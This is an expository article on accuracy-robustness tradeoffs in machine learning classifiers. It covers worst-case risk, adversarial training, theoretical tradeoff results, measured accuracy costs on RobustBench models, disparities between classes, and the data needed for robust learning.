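# Robustness tradeoffs in machine learning systems: what robustness costs and what a system should be robust to

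## What performance, robustness and an uncertainty set mean

Robustness is the ability of a system to keep working when conditions differ from the ones its designers planned for. Machine learning systems, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data, can do very well in tests and then fail in use. Freiesleben and Grote (2023) collect several cases in *Beyond generalization*. A model that graded eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy as well as certified ophthalmologists could not grade many of the photographs from clinics in Thailand, where the lighting was poor. A coloured patch in the scene disabled part of the vision system of self-driving cars. Developers can train or design a system to withstand changes like these, but doing so often reduces its performance under ordinary conditions. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is avoidable.

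### From average loss to worst-case loss

A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ scores one prediction, where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the correct answer and $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the model. The loss is small when the model's answer agrees with $y$ and larger when it does not. The simplest version is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The expected loss, or risk, is the average of $L$ over the whole population $\mathcal{D}$ of cases. Developers never have the whole population, so they minimise the average loss on a training set, as Liu (2026) sets out in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*. They use a separate test set to estimate how the trained model would do on the rest of the population.

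Nominal performance is how well a system does under the conditions its developers designed or trained it for. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, the usual measure is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test examples it classifies correctly.

A system can perform well on average and terribly in the worst case. Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrated this in an interview with Beyer (2015), in *Machine learning in the wild*. His example was the sum of twenty numbers, each either 1 or −1. If coin flips decide the signs, the sum averages zero and usually lands within about five of it. If an opponent picks the signs to make the sum as large as possible, it is 20, which coin flips would produce about once in a million tries. Recht said that machine learning researchers almost always plan for the average case, while control theorists, who work on systems such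 as autopilots, plan for the worst case.

Planning for an opponent requires some limit on what the opponent may do. An uncertainty set is the collection of changes against which the designer wants a guarantee, and worst-case risk is the expected loss when the most harmful member of that set occurs. For changes to inputs, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the designer's aim as

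$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The innermost part is the loss on an example after the change $\delta$ in the set $\mathcal{S}$ that raises it the most. The next part averages that loss over the population, and the outermost part selects the model with the lowest average. If $\mathcal{S}$ allows no change, the formula reduces to ordinary expected loss. Mądry and colleagues mostly used a set in which the value of every pixel in an image can change by up to a small amount $\varepsilon$.

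Adversarial training is the standard way to approximate a solution. At each step the training program searches $\mathcal{S}$ for altered copies of the training examples with high loss, then updates the model on them. The search follows the slope of the loss and can miss the worst change, so robust accuracy (the share of test examples a classifier gets right whichever allowed change occurs) is hard to measure exactly. Researchers normally report accuracy under the strongest attack they have, and a better attack could lower the figure. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best network that Mądry and colleagues trained got 46% right against their strongest attacks and 64% against weaker ones that had no direct access to the network.

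Uncertainty can also concern the population. A distribution shift is a difference between the population a system learned from and the one it meets in use. Freiesleben and Grote imagine a model that diagnoses COVID-19 from symptoms in data from 2020; by the end of 2022 dry cough and loss of smell had become less common signs of the disease. The uncertainty set is then a set $\mathcal{U}$ of populations, and the maximum moves outside the average:

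$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big].$$

The opponent here picks one population for the whole system, where before it picked a separate change for every example.

Control engineers are also uncertain about the physical system they are trying to control. In a feedback loop, sensors measure the system's output and a controller uses the measurement to set the next input. Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990), in *Feedback Control Theory*, give the example of the Keck telescope in Hawaii, whose mirror has 36 hexagonal segments. Gravity, temperature and wind disturb the segments, sensors in the gaps measure how far neighbouring segments are out of line, and actuators push them back. The engineer's model of the segments is never exact, so the uncertainty set is a family of models around a nominal one. The stability margin is how far the true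 system can differ from its model before the loop becomes unstable. A learned component in such a loop may lose some of its statistical guarantees, because, as *Reliable Machine Learning in Feedback Systems* points out, guarantees for static datasets do not always hold once the system changes over time.

### What a claim of robustness has to name

"This model is robust" is an incomplete sentence. Freiesleben and Grote argue that a usable claim has four parts: the thing that must stay stable (the target), the thing that may change (the modifier), the range of changes under consideration (the domain), and how much movement in the target is acceptable (the tolerance). In symbols, a target $T$ is robust to a modifier $M$ over a domain $D_M$ with tolerance $\alpha$ if

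$$d\big(T,\; T\,|\,do(M=m)\big) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \in D_M,$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance and $do(M=m)$ means that someone intervenes to set $M$ to the value $m$. A complete claim might be that a COVID-19 classifier loses no more than three points of accuracy when the X-rays come from any of five named scanners. Without the list of scanners nobody could check it.

The domain serves as the uncertainty set, and it can't include everything. Freiesleben and Grote cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that every model's performance drops on some population. Doyle and colleagues had already set out much the same requirement in control, where robustness needs a controller, a set of possible systems, and a characteristic that must hold for every system in the set. They don't list a tolerance separately, but the characteristic can include one, as in "the tracking error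 stays below this bound".

If robustness is defined as stability, a classifier that answers "+1" to every input is perfectly robust, even though it is useless. Recht made the same point to Beyer when he remarked that the most robust system is the one that does nothing. Freiesleben and Grote avoid this problem by asking about robustness only once a model already does well under ordinary conditions. Worst-case risk avoids it more directly, since a wrong answer counts as a loss even if it was also wrong before the change.

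Liu separates three quantities that papers confuse. The confusion makes some compatible claims look contradictory. One can compare a model's answer on an altered input with the correct label of the original input, with the model's answer on the original input, or with the correct label of the altered input. With two equally common classes, a classifier that always answers "+1" scores 50% on the first comparison and 100% on the second. The third comparison matters when the alteration changes the correct label. If someone redraws a handwritten 3 as an 8, a model that still answers "3" is stable but wrong. Robust accuracy as defined above uses the original label, which makes sense only if no alteration in the uncertainty set changes the true class.

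### A two-class example

Suppose that points on a line come from two equally common classes, centred at −1 and +1. Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 scatters the points around each centre. A classifier answers "+1" for any point above a threshold of 0 and "−1" for any point below it.

The threshold is then two standard deviations from either centre. A bell curve has 97.7% of its mass on the near side of such a line, so clean accuracy is 97.7%. If an adversary can shift each point by up to 0.5, the most harmful shift is always towards the threshold, and a point from the +1 class is still classified correctly only if it started above 0.5. That cutoff is one standard deviation from the centre, so robust accuracy is 84.1%. The difference between one system's nominal and worst-case performance is called the robustness gap, and here it is 13.6 points.

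A threshold of 0 is also best under attack. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) shows that shifting every point 0.5 towards the threshold has the same effect as moving the class centres to −0.5 and +0.5, and by symmetry the best threshold for the new problem is still 0. A threshold of 0.2 would lower clean accuracy to 96.9% and robust accuracy to 82.2%. The paper's theorem covers classifiers of every form, so a neural network could not beat the threshold of 0 either. Robust accuracy is lower than clean accuracy here, but there is no tradeoff between them because the same system is best on both.

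Robust accuracy depends heavily on the size of the uncertainty set. With the threshold at 0, it is 93.3% if the adversary can shift points by up to 0.25, 69.1% for shifts of up to 0.75, and 50% for shifts of up to 1. A classifier that always answers "+1" also gets 50%.

The best threshold also depends on class frequencies. If four in five points come from the −1 class, it is about 0.17 for unaltered points and about 0.35 against shifts of 0.5. Choosing a threshold then involves a tradeoff, because the system that is best on one measure is not best on the other.

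### A frontier, a shortfall and a law

Unlike a robustness gap, which is a property of one system, a tradeoff is a property of a whole range of systems. Dobriban and colleagues picture every possible classifier as a point on a plane, with ordinary risk on one axis and worst-case risk on the other. The frontier is the set of classifiers for which neither risk can fall without the other rising. They work out the frontier exactly for two classes whose data follow bell curves. More data or computation doesn't move this frontier, but a different data distribution or uncertainty set could make the tradeoff larger or remove it.

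Much of the evidence cited for a tradeoff is that clean accuracy drops after adversarial training. That drop might reflect the frontier between accuracy and robustness, or a shortfall of the training method. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that the conflict is real in at least one simple setting. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found that the classes in real image datasets lie far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, and attributed the loss of accuracy to current methods. Both can be right, since they concern different data.

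Both explanations can also be true at once. In *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) calculated how much clean accuracy the best possible robust classifier loses when the data form two bell-curve classes in many dimensions. Some loss is nearly always unavoidable, but even in the worst case it grows only with the square of $\varepsilon$, so it is tiny for small changes. They note that practical algorithms rarely come close to this optimum. If real images behave at all like their model, most of the accuracy lost in adversarial training is lost because the algorithms fall short of the best possible robust classifier. That is a big assumption, because photographs do not follow bell curves.

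*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and found that the more accurate ones were generally less robust. A comparison of existing classifiers doesn't show whether a new one could be both more accurate and more robust.

A law is a stronger claim than a frontier or a shortfall because it constrains every system of a given class, whatever the designer's goal. For instance, Doyle and colleagues show that in a standard feedback loop, one quantity that governs tracking error and another that governs sensitivity to modelling error always add up to one, so no controller can make both very small at the same frequency. A better algorithm can remove a shortfall but can't move a frontier, and the only way to avoid a law is to build a system outside the class it covers.

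### How four fields came to the subject

Parrilo (2019), in *(Robust) Control Theory Fundamentals*, dates robust statistics to the 1960s, robust control to the 1980s, robust optimisation to the 1990s and robust machine learning to about 2015. Statisticians worried that a few bad observations could throw off an estimate. In control, model uncertainty was an old concern that had been neglected. Doyle and colleagues write that researchers returned to Hendrik Bode's classical work only in the early 1980s, and found a way to describe uncertainty that they could calculate with. Researchers in optimisation wanted plans that stay workable for every value an uncertain quantity might take. The min-max form is older than most of this work, and Mądry and colleagues trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald. They applied it to deep neural networks after others had found that changes too small for a person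 to notice could make such networks misclassify images.

The opposite mistake is to give up performance to guard against changes that rarely or never occur. Control engineers call such a design conservative. Designs are often conservative for mathematical convenience. When the true uncertainty set is too awkward to work with, the engineer designs for a larger, simpler set that contains it. The resulting controller may perform worse on the true set than another controller would.

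All four fields face the same three questions. What do performance and robustness trade off against, and how much of the tradeoff is unavoidable? How should a designer specify the changes a system must withstand, when too small a set leaves it exposed and too large a set makes it conservative? And can anyone describe these tradeoffs without an objective to optimise? The min-max formula presupposes one, and Recht has come to doubt that it is the right foundation. In the blog post *At least it's an ethos?*, Recht (2026) argues that designers who only minimise cost get cheap and fragile systems, and that real robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes.

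## Why accuracy and robustness can conflict in a classifier

A classifier can become very accurate by combining many weakly predictive features, each of which an adversary can reverse with a small change to the input. Tsipras and colleagues used such a case to prove that accuracy and robustness can conflict. Their example is artificial, and most of the later debate is about how closely real data resemble it.

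### One strong feature and many weak ones

Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $d+1$ numerical features. The first feature equals the label with probability $p$ and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other $d$ features follow bell curves with variance 1 and a mean of $\eta$ times the label, where $\eta$ is small:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1).$$

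With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d} = 0.03$, the first feature is right 95% of the time, while the sign of any single weak feature is right only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features keeps the mean at 0.03 times the label but cuts the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time.

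If an adversary can change each feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06, the most harmful attack on the averaging classifier is to push every weak feature away from the label. This moves the mean of the average from 0.03 to −0.03 times the label, and the classifier's accuracy falls to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the sign of the first feature keeps its 95% accuracy, because a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into a negative number.

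One might hope for a cleverer classifier that comes close to 99.87% on unaltered examples and 95% under attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that none exists. If a classifier of any kind has clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With $p = 0.95$ the fraction is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, which a classifier can reach using only the first feature.

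The factor of 19 comes from how often the first feature is right. When an adversary shifts the weak features of a +1 example by $2\eta$, they follow exactly the distribution that weak features have in the −1 class. If the example's first feature is right, the altered example looks just like an ordinary −1 example whose first feature is wrong, so no classifier can treat the two differently. A classifier that labels them +1 is right about the attacked example and wrong about the ordinary one. The first feature is right in 95% of the examples in each class and wrong in 5%, so each point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

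This argument doesn't depend on the size of the training set, so a shortage of data can't be the cause here. The training goal does matter a great deal. For slightly larger $\eta$ (at least $4/\sqrt{d}$) and $p$ up to 0.975, Tsipras and colleagues showed that a standard linear support vector machine has above 99% clean accuracy but below 1% robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Training the same kind of classifier on the adversarial loss makes its clean and robust accuracy both equal to $p$.

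A change of 0.06 is small for any one feature, but applied to 10,000 features at once it moves the weak features the whole distance between the centres of the two classes. The altered example then usually looks more like a member of the other class. The classifier's answer counts as an error only because robust accuracy keeps the original label, so what one can conclude from the result depends on whether it is reasonable to require robustness to this uncertainty set.

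Tsipras and colleagues also looked for a similar effect in real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. The ordinary classifier gave some weight to pixels that were only weakly related to the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels whose relation to the label fell below a certain strength. They also got a robust classifier without adversarial training by training an ordinary one on only the strongly related pixels. As they included more pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

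### Natural error and boundary error

A classifier can fail under attack for two reasons, and Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated them:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f).$$

For a classifier $f$, the robust error on the left is 100% minus its robust accuracy, and the natural error is 100% minus its clean accuracy. The boundary error is the share of examples that $f$ classifies correctly but that an allowed change can push across its decision boundary. It is the same quantity as the robustness gap, which was 13.6 points in the earlier example of two bell curves on a line.

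A tradeoff exists when moving the boundary away from the data makes the classifier wrong about more unaltered examples. The equation is true of every classifier, so it doesn't establish that this happens. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme case in which it does. They cut the line from 0 to 1 into strips of width $\varepsilon$ whose labels alternate between −1 and +1. A classifier that follows the strips makes no natural errors, but every point lies within $\varepsilon$ of a strip with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "+1" has natural and robust errors of 50% each, and no classifier has a lower robust error.

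They used the split to design a training method called TRADES, which minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\, L(f(x), y) \;+\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x), f(x')) \,\Big].$$

The first term penalises wrong answers on unaltered inputs. The second penalises any difference between the model's outputs on the original and on the altered input, whether or not the original output was right. The weight $1/\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. On CIFAR10, with a change of up to 0.031 in each pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1), raising the weight had these effects on one network:

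| Weight $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

Between the first and second rows, the network gains about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it loses, but between the second and third rows it gains only about one. On MNIST, the same method barely reduced clean accuracy, which fell from 99.4% to 99.2% over the same range of weights while robust accuracy rose from 91.1% to 95.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is probably because the digits are an easier task.

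The table shows results for one method on one network, not the best achievable tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy. In the same paper, a wider network trained by the same method with a weight of 6 reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% robust accuracy, both higher than in the table's last row.

### Predictive but fragile features

The weak features in the construction carry information about the label, so if photographs contain such features, a network that learns to ignore them should lose accuracy. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that photographs do contain them. On their account, adversarial examples come from "non-robust features", which are patterns that predict the label very well but that a small change can reverse and people can't make sense of.

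"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment in which training images were altered slightly so that a network would assign each one to a wrong class, then labelled with that class. To a person, the dataset looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs called cats. Yet a new network trained on it learned to classify ordinary images correctly. Learning from the visible content would have taught it to call dogs cats, so the slight alterations must have contained patterns that are also present in real cats.

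*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of the finding, points out that the fragile features work on new data, so they aren't merely noise that a network memorised from its training set. It adds that these features explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another with a different design and different training data, since both networks have learned the same features. The essay also reports an experiment that complicates the claim that people can't make sense of these features. Researchers showed people adversarial images with a choice of labels and asked which label a computer would pick. For most of the images, people chose correctly at rates well above chance.

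The comparison of 18 ImageNet classifiers in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* fits this account. Classifying ImageNet images requires fine distinctions, such as between breeds of dog. A model gains accuracy by becoming sensitive to the small details that separate two breeds, but a small change to an image can then switch its prediction from one breed to the other. In the curve fitted in the paper, the size of the change needed to fool a model shrinks with the logarithm of the model's error rate. On that curve, fooling a model with 80% accuracy takes a change about a third as large as fooling one with 60% accuracy.

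A newer explanation attributes the weakness to how the network represents features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) start from the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap, which is called superposition. Ordinary inputs activate only a few features, so there is little interference between them. An adversary can activate many features slightly at once, and the interference adds up. Gorton and Lewis measured the overlap directly in small artificial networks that represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. More overlap made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In the pair of networks they examined closely, the vulnerable one had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one.

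Gorton and Lewis give a different reason for the loss of accuracy. Overlap between features (superposition) lets a network hold more of them, so a network that has to reduce overlap has less capacity left for the task. A larger network might recover the lost accuracy, whereas no network could in the construction of Tsipras and colleagues. The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. Nobody can yet control the amount of overlap in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis could only show that more robust versions of one (ResNet18) score better on an indirect measure of it. They claim that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples, and leave open whether it is the main one. The two accounts are compatible because the overlapping features may themselves be useful, which is how Gorton and Lewis explain the mislabelled-image experiment.

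### The distance between classes

In both proofs of a tradeoff discussed so far, the classes touch or overlap. In the example from Zhang and colleagues, neighbouring strips share an edge, and in the other, the bell curves overlap everywhere. Yang and colleagues' finding is an objection to both, because the classes in the image datasets they measured are separated by more than the changes researchers normally allow.

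A classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust if examples from different classes are far enough apart. Suppose that any two such examples are at least $2r$ apart, and that the adversary can move an input by less than $r$. An altered input is then less than $r$ from its original and, by the triangle inequality, more than $r$ from every example of any other class. A rule that gives each input the class of the nearest example in the population therefore classifies every original and altered input correctly, so natural error and boundary error are both zero.

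This is a serious objection to treating the tradeoff as inherent in image classification, but it has two weak points. Yang and colleagues could measure distances only between images in the datasets, and the wider population may contain pairs that are closer together. The nearest-example rule also requires knowledge of the whole population, including future examples, so its existence doesn't mean that anyone can learn it from a training set.

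*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that a robust classifier can exist even when no learning algorithm can find it. Its theorem concerns a family of artificial populations in which one fragile feature always has the same sign as the label, so a learning algorithm can easily find a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy. Sturdier features also determine the label, through a rule that differs from one population to the next. A classifier that knows the rule has 100% robust accuracy, because small changes can't flip the signs of the sturdy features. But every learning algorithm's robust accuracy, averaged over the family, is below 51%, roughly what guessing would give. Yang and colleagues could therefore be right that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but too optimistic in blaming current training methods if no method could find it from the available data.

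People seem to be a counterexample, since small changes to an image don't disturb human vision. Tsipras and colleagues replied that people are less accurate than the best models on certain benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile features that people ignore. They added that even where a perfect classifier exists, today's models may get their accuracy from fragile features and so lose some of it when robust training removes those features. Here they concede a good deal to Yang and colleagues, because they attribute the loss to today's models.

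### Models that are too simple

Nakkiran located the problem in the models. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) he described a classification problem in which every linear classifier satisfies

$$(\text{robust risk}) + (\text{standard risk})^{\gamma} \ge 1 \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0,$$

where standard risk is the natural error and robust risk is the robust error. As a linear classifier's standard risk approaches zero, its robust risk has to approach 100%. Nakkiran's explanation was that linear classifiers are too rigid, and that a good classifier on both measures has to come from a more complex class of models. This would account for the gap between what Yang and colleagues say is possible and what trained networks achieve.

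The argument doesn't apply to every example. The theorem stated by Tsipras and colleagues covers any classifier, so a more complex model can't avoid the tradeoff in their construction. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, instead describe the construction as a result about linear classifiers.

Morris and colleagues ask how much accuracy robustness costs when the model can be as complex as it likes. They compare two classifiers. One is the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error on unaltered data. The other has the lowest possible error against an adversary who can move each input by up to $\varepsilon$. They measure how far apart the two are by what they call geometric accuracy, the Hausdorff distance between the regions that the classifiers assign to a class. This is the greatest distance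 from any point in one region to the nearest point of the other, so a small value means that the two boundaries nearly coincide. Within any bounded part of the space, this distance is at most

- a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if the Bayes boundary may have corners,
- a constant times $\varepsilon$ if the boundary is smooth.

They also argue, with examples, that neither rate can be improved. The theorem assumes that the class densities vary continuously and that, near the boundary, the gap between them grows at a steady rate with distance from it.

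The one-dimensional example with unequal classes illustrates the second rate. When four in five points come from the −1 class, the best threshold is 0.173 for unaltered points and $0.173/(1-\varepsilon)$ against shifts of up to $\varepsilon$. Halving $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.05 roughly halves the distance between the two thresholds, from about 0.019 to about 0.009.

The loss in clean accuracy is smaller still. Close to the Bayes boundary, the two classes are almost equally likely, so a classifier whose boundary is slightly off makes few extra mistakes. If the shift in the boundary is proportional to $\varepsilon$, the extra error is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which agrees with Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues' calculation for classes with bell-curve distributions.

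Such a small loss is consistent with the 19-to-1 exchange rate. The constants in the bound depend on the data and usually grow with the number of dimensions. The construction has thousands of dimensions and an adversary who can cross the whole distance between the classes. It also violates the theorem's assumption about densities, because its first feature takes only two values. The guarantee for finite training sets has little practical use for images, because the number of examples it requires grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

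### Features with unequal noise

A second theoretical result from 2026 shows a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness that persists even with unlimited data, in a model related to modern language models. Transformers can learn a task from examples in their input without changing their parameters, which is called in-context learning. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies this ability in a simplified transformer with linear attention. The model is given labelled, unaltered examples from two classes whose data follow bell curves, and then classifies one new input that an adversary may have altered. It is trained on many such tasks, each with the data rotated in a different random direction.

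With enough layers, tasks and examples, the adversarially trained transformer gets arbitrarily close to the lowest robust error possible for any classifier, even on tasks it never saw in training. Kumano proves that it can still lose clean accuracy, however many tasks and examples there are. Since the training method leaves no shortfall in robust accuracy, this loss comes from the frontier between clean and robust accuracy.

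The formula for the best robust classifier explains why. When the features are independent, it gives feature $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i + \tau},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the feature's mean (times the label), $\lambda_i$ is its variance, and $\tau$ is zero without an adversary and grows with the adversary's budget. Without an adversary, a feature with a small mean gets a large weight if its variance is smaller still, because it is faint but reliable. As $\tau$ grows the variances matter less, and the weights shift towards features with large means, which are harder to reverse.

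In a two-feature example, the first feature has mean 1 and variance 1, the second has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01, and the adversary can move the input by a total distance of up to 0.3. The best classifier for unaltered data gives the second feature 20 times the weight of the first, and gets 98.7% clean and 32.6% robust accuracy. The best robust classifier gives the second feature slightly less weight than the first, and gets 87.8% clean and 78.0% robust accuracy. If both features had the same variance, $\tau$ would scale both weights equally and the two classifiers would be identical. Under Kumano's theorem for ordinary training, a transformer likewise does not reach the best robust error unless all the useful directions in the data are equally noisy.

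In this setting, the conflict requires only faint, reliable features alongside strong, noisy ones, a much less extreme condition than the one in Tsipras and colleagues' design. But bell-curve classes overlap, so the objection about class separation applies here too.

### The measured cost in image classifiers

Papers on robust classifiers normally report the new model's clean and robust accuracy, but seldom how accurate an ordinary model would have been. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) supplies that comparison for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests robust models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The leaderboard has four tracks, which differ in dataset and uncertainty set. In three of them, the adversary can change every pixel by up to 8/255 of the full range for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), or 4/255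 for ImageNet. In the fourth, it can move a CIFAR-10 image by a total distance of up to 0.5.

The measured loss of accuracy depends on which ordinary model a robust one is compared with. Bunzel compared robust models with the best ordinary model on public leaderboards, the median one, the median of the top ten, the best one available when the robust model came out, and an ordinary model with the same architecture. The last comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of robust training. Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture of 94 models and used a related architecture instead, so the table also gives the gap for exact matches alone. All gaps are average differences in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

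| Track | Robust models | Mean clean / robust accuracy (%) | Below best ordinary model | Below same or similar architecture | Below exact match (models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, per pixel | 98 | 87.5 / 53.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, total distance | 20 | 91.8 / 76.4 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, per pixel | 38 | 66.6 / 32.1 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10) |
| ImageNet, per pixel | 30 | 73.1 / 46.7 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30) |

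When robust models are compared with ordinary models of exactly the same architecture, the average accuracy loss ranges from 4.0 to 14.0 points. The gap to the best ordinary model is much larger, partly because some robust models use older or weaker architectures. No robust model in the collection beats the ordinary baseline for its own or a similar architecture by more than 0.4 points.

Even when an ordinary and a robust model match exactly, their training recipes may differ, because Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and model collections. About a quarter of the robust models in the main CIFAR-10 track and in the CIFAR-100 track also had extra training data. The ordinary ImageNet baselines come from older recipes that later ones have improved on. Both the extra data and the older baselines make the robust models look better by comparison, so the true loss of accuracy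 at equal effort may be larger.

The most robust model on the main CIFAR-10 track has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. (Some captions in the paper give lower maximums, but its own results contradict them.) The model's clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model. It is still well ahead of the network from Mądry and colleagues on both measures. That network had 87.3% clean and 47.0% robust accuracy when Zhang and colleagues tested it on nearly the same uncertainty set, with a weaker attack than AutoAttack. Within the track, the ten most robust models average 93.7% clean accuracy, compared with 87.5% for all models. If most models were near the frontier, the most robust ones would tend to be the least accurate. Much of the accuracy lost in earlier models must therefore have been due to shortcomings in the methods, the data or the networks.

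It is unclear how much of the remaining loss in accuracy is unavoidable. The average clean accuracy of new robust models on ImageNet rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary model. On CIFAR-10, the average peaked at 93.2% in 2023 and fell to 91.4% in 2024.

The newest models in *VanillaBench* date from 2024. More recent figures come from Kumano, who also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on two-way image classification and tested them on classes absent from training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, another photograph collection, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4% while clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%. That fall is no larger than the typical variation between training runs, so it is weak evidence that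 adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on Caltech-256. Because the models are small and the two-way tasks are easy, we can infer little from these results about how a state-of-the-art robust classifier would compare today.

### Uneven losses across classes

An average loss of a few percentage points can hide a much larger loss for some classes. Suppose four in five points in the one-dimensional example come from the −1 class. Moving the threshold from 0.17, which is best for clean accuracy, to 0.35, which is best against shifts of 0.5, lowers overall clean accuracy by about half a percentage point. Accuracy on the −1 class rises from 99.1% to 99.6%, while accuracy on the rarer +1 class falls from 95.1% to 90.4%.

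*To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found serious disparities between classes in adversarially trained networks, in both clean and robust accuracy, and supported the finding with a theoretical analysis. Unequal class frequencies can't fully explain these disparities, because later work also finds them on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in every class. Some classes are harder to separate from their neighbours, and a boundary that has to keep its distance from examples on both sides leaves those classes less room.

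The same paper proposed a training framework, Fair Robust Learning, to reduce the disparity. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) distinguished two sources of imbalance. Adversaries can push examples out of some classes more easily than out of others, and the examples they push out tend to land in particular classes. Its method balances both during training, and it reports a significant improvement. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) reviewed these and other attempts and judged the fairness of adversarially trained models "still not satisfying". Someone choosing a robust classifier for a task in which particular classes matter, such as a rare disease or pedestrians in a street scene, would need its clean and robust accuracy for each class, because the overall figures can be good even when accuracy on those classes is poor.

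## What robustness costs in data, model size and computation

Training a robust classifier takes more examples than training an ordinary one, and usually a larger network and far more computation. If a developer has too little of any of these, robust training may reduce accuracy even where the best possible classifier would lose none. Theorems show how much data and how many parameters robustness requires in idealised settings, while the evidence on computation comes from fitting curves to the results of many trained networks.

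### How many examples a robust classifier needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, describe a problem in which one example is enough for an accurate classifier but a robust one needs many. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and $d$ features. The two classes have opposite centres, $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$, and bell-curve noise scatters the examples around them:

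$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \|\theta^*\| = \sqrt{d}, \qquad \sigma \approx c\,d^{1/4}.$$

The learner isn't given $\theta^*$, but it can multiply the features of a single example by that example's label and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. If the constant $c$ is small enough, this classifier has a clean error of at most 1%.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, every entry of $\theta^*$ is 1 or −1, and $\sigma$ is 6. The noise is so large that each weight has only a 57% chance of having the right sign, but the errors mostly cancel over 10,000 weights. The classifier's score for a new example (the weighted sum of its features, times its label) averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 3,650, so clean accuracy is about 99.7%.

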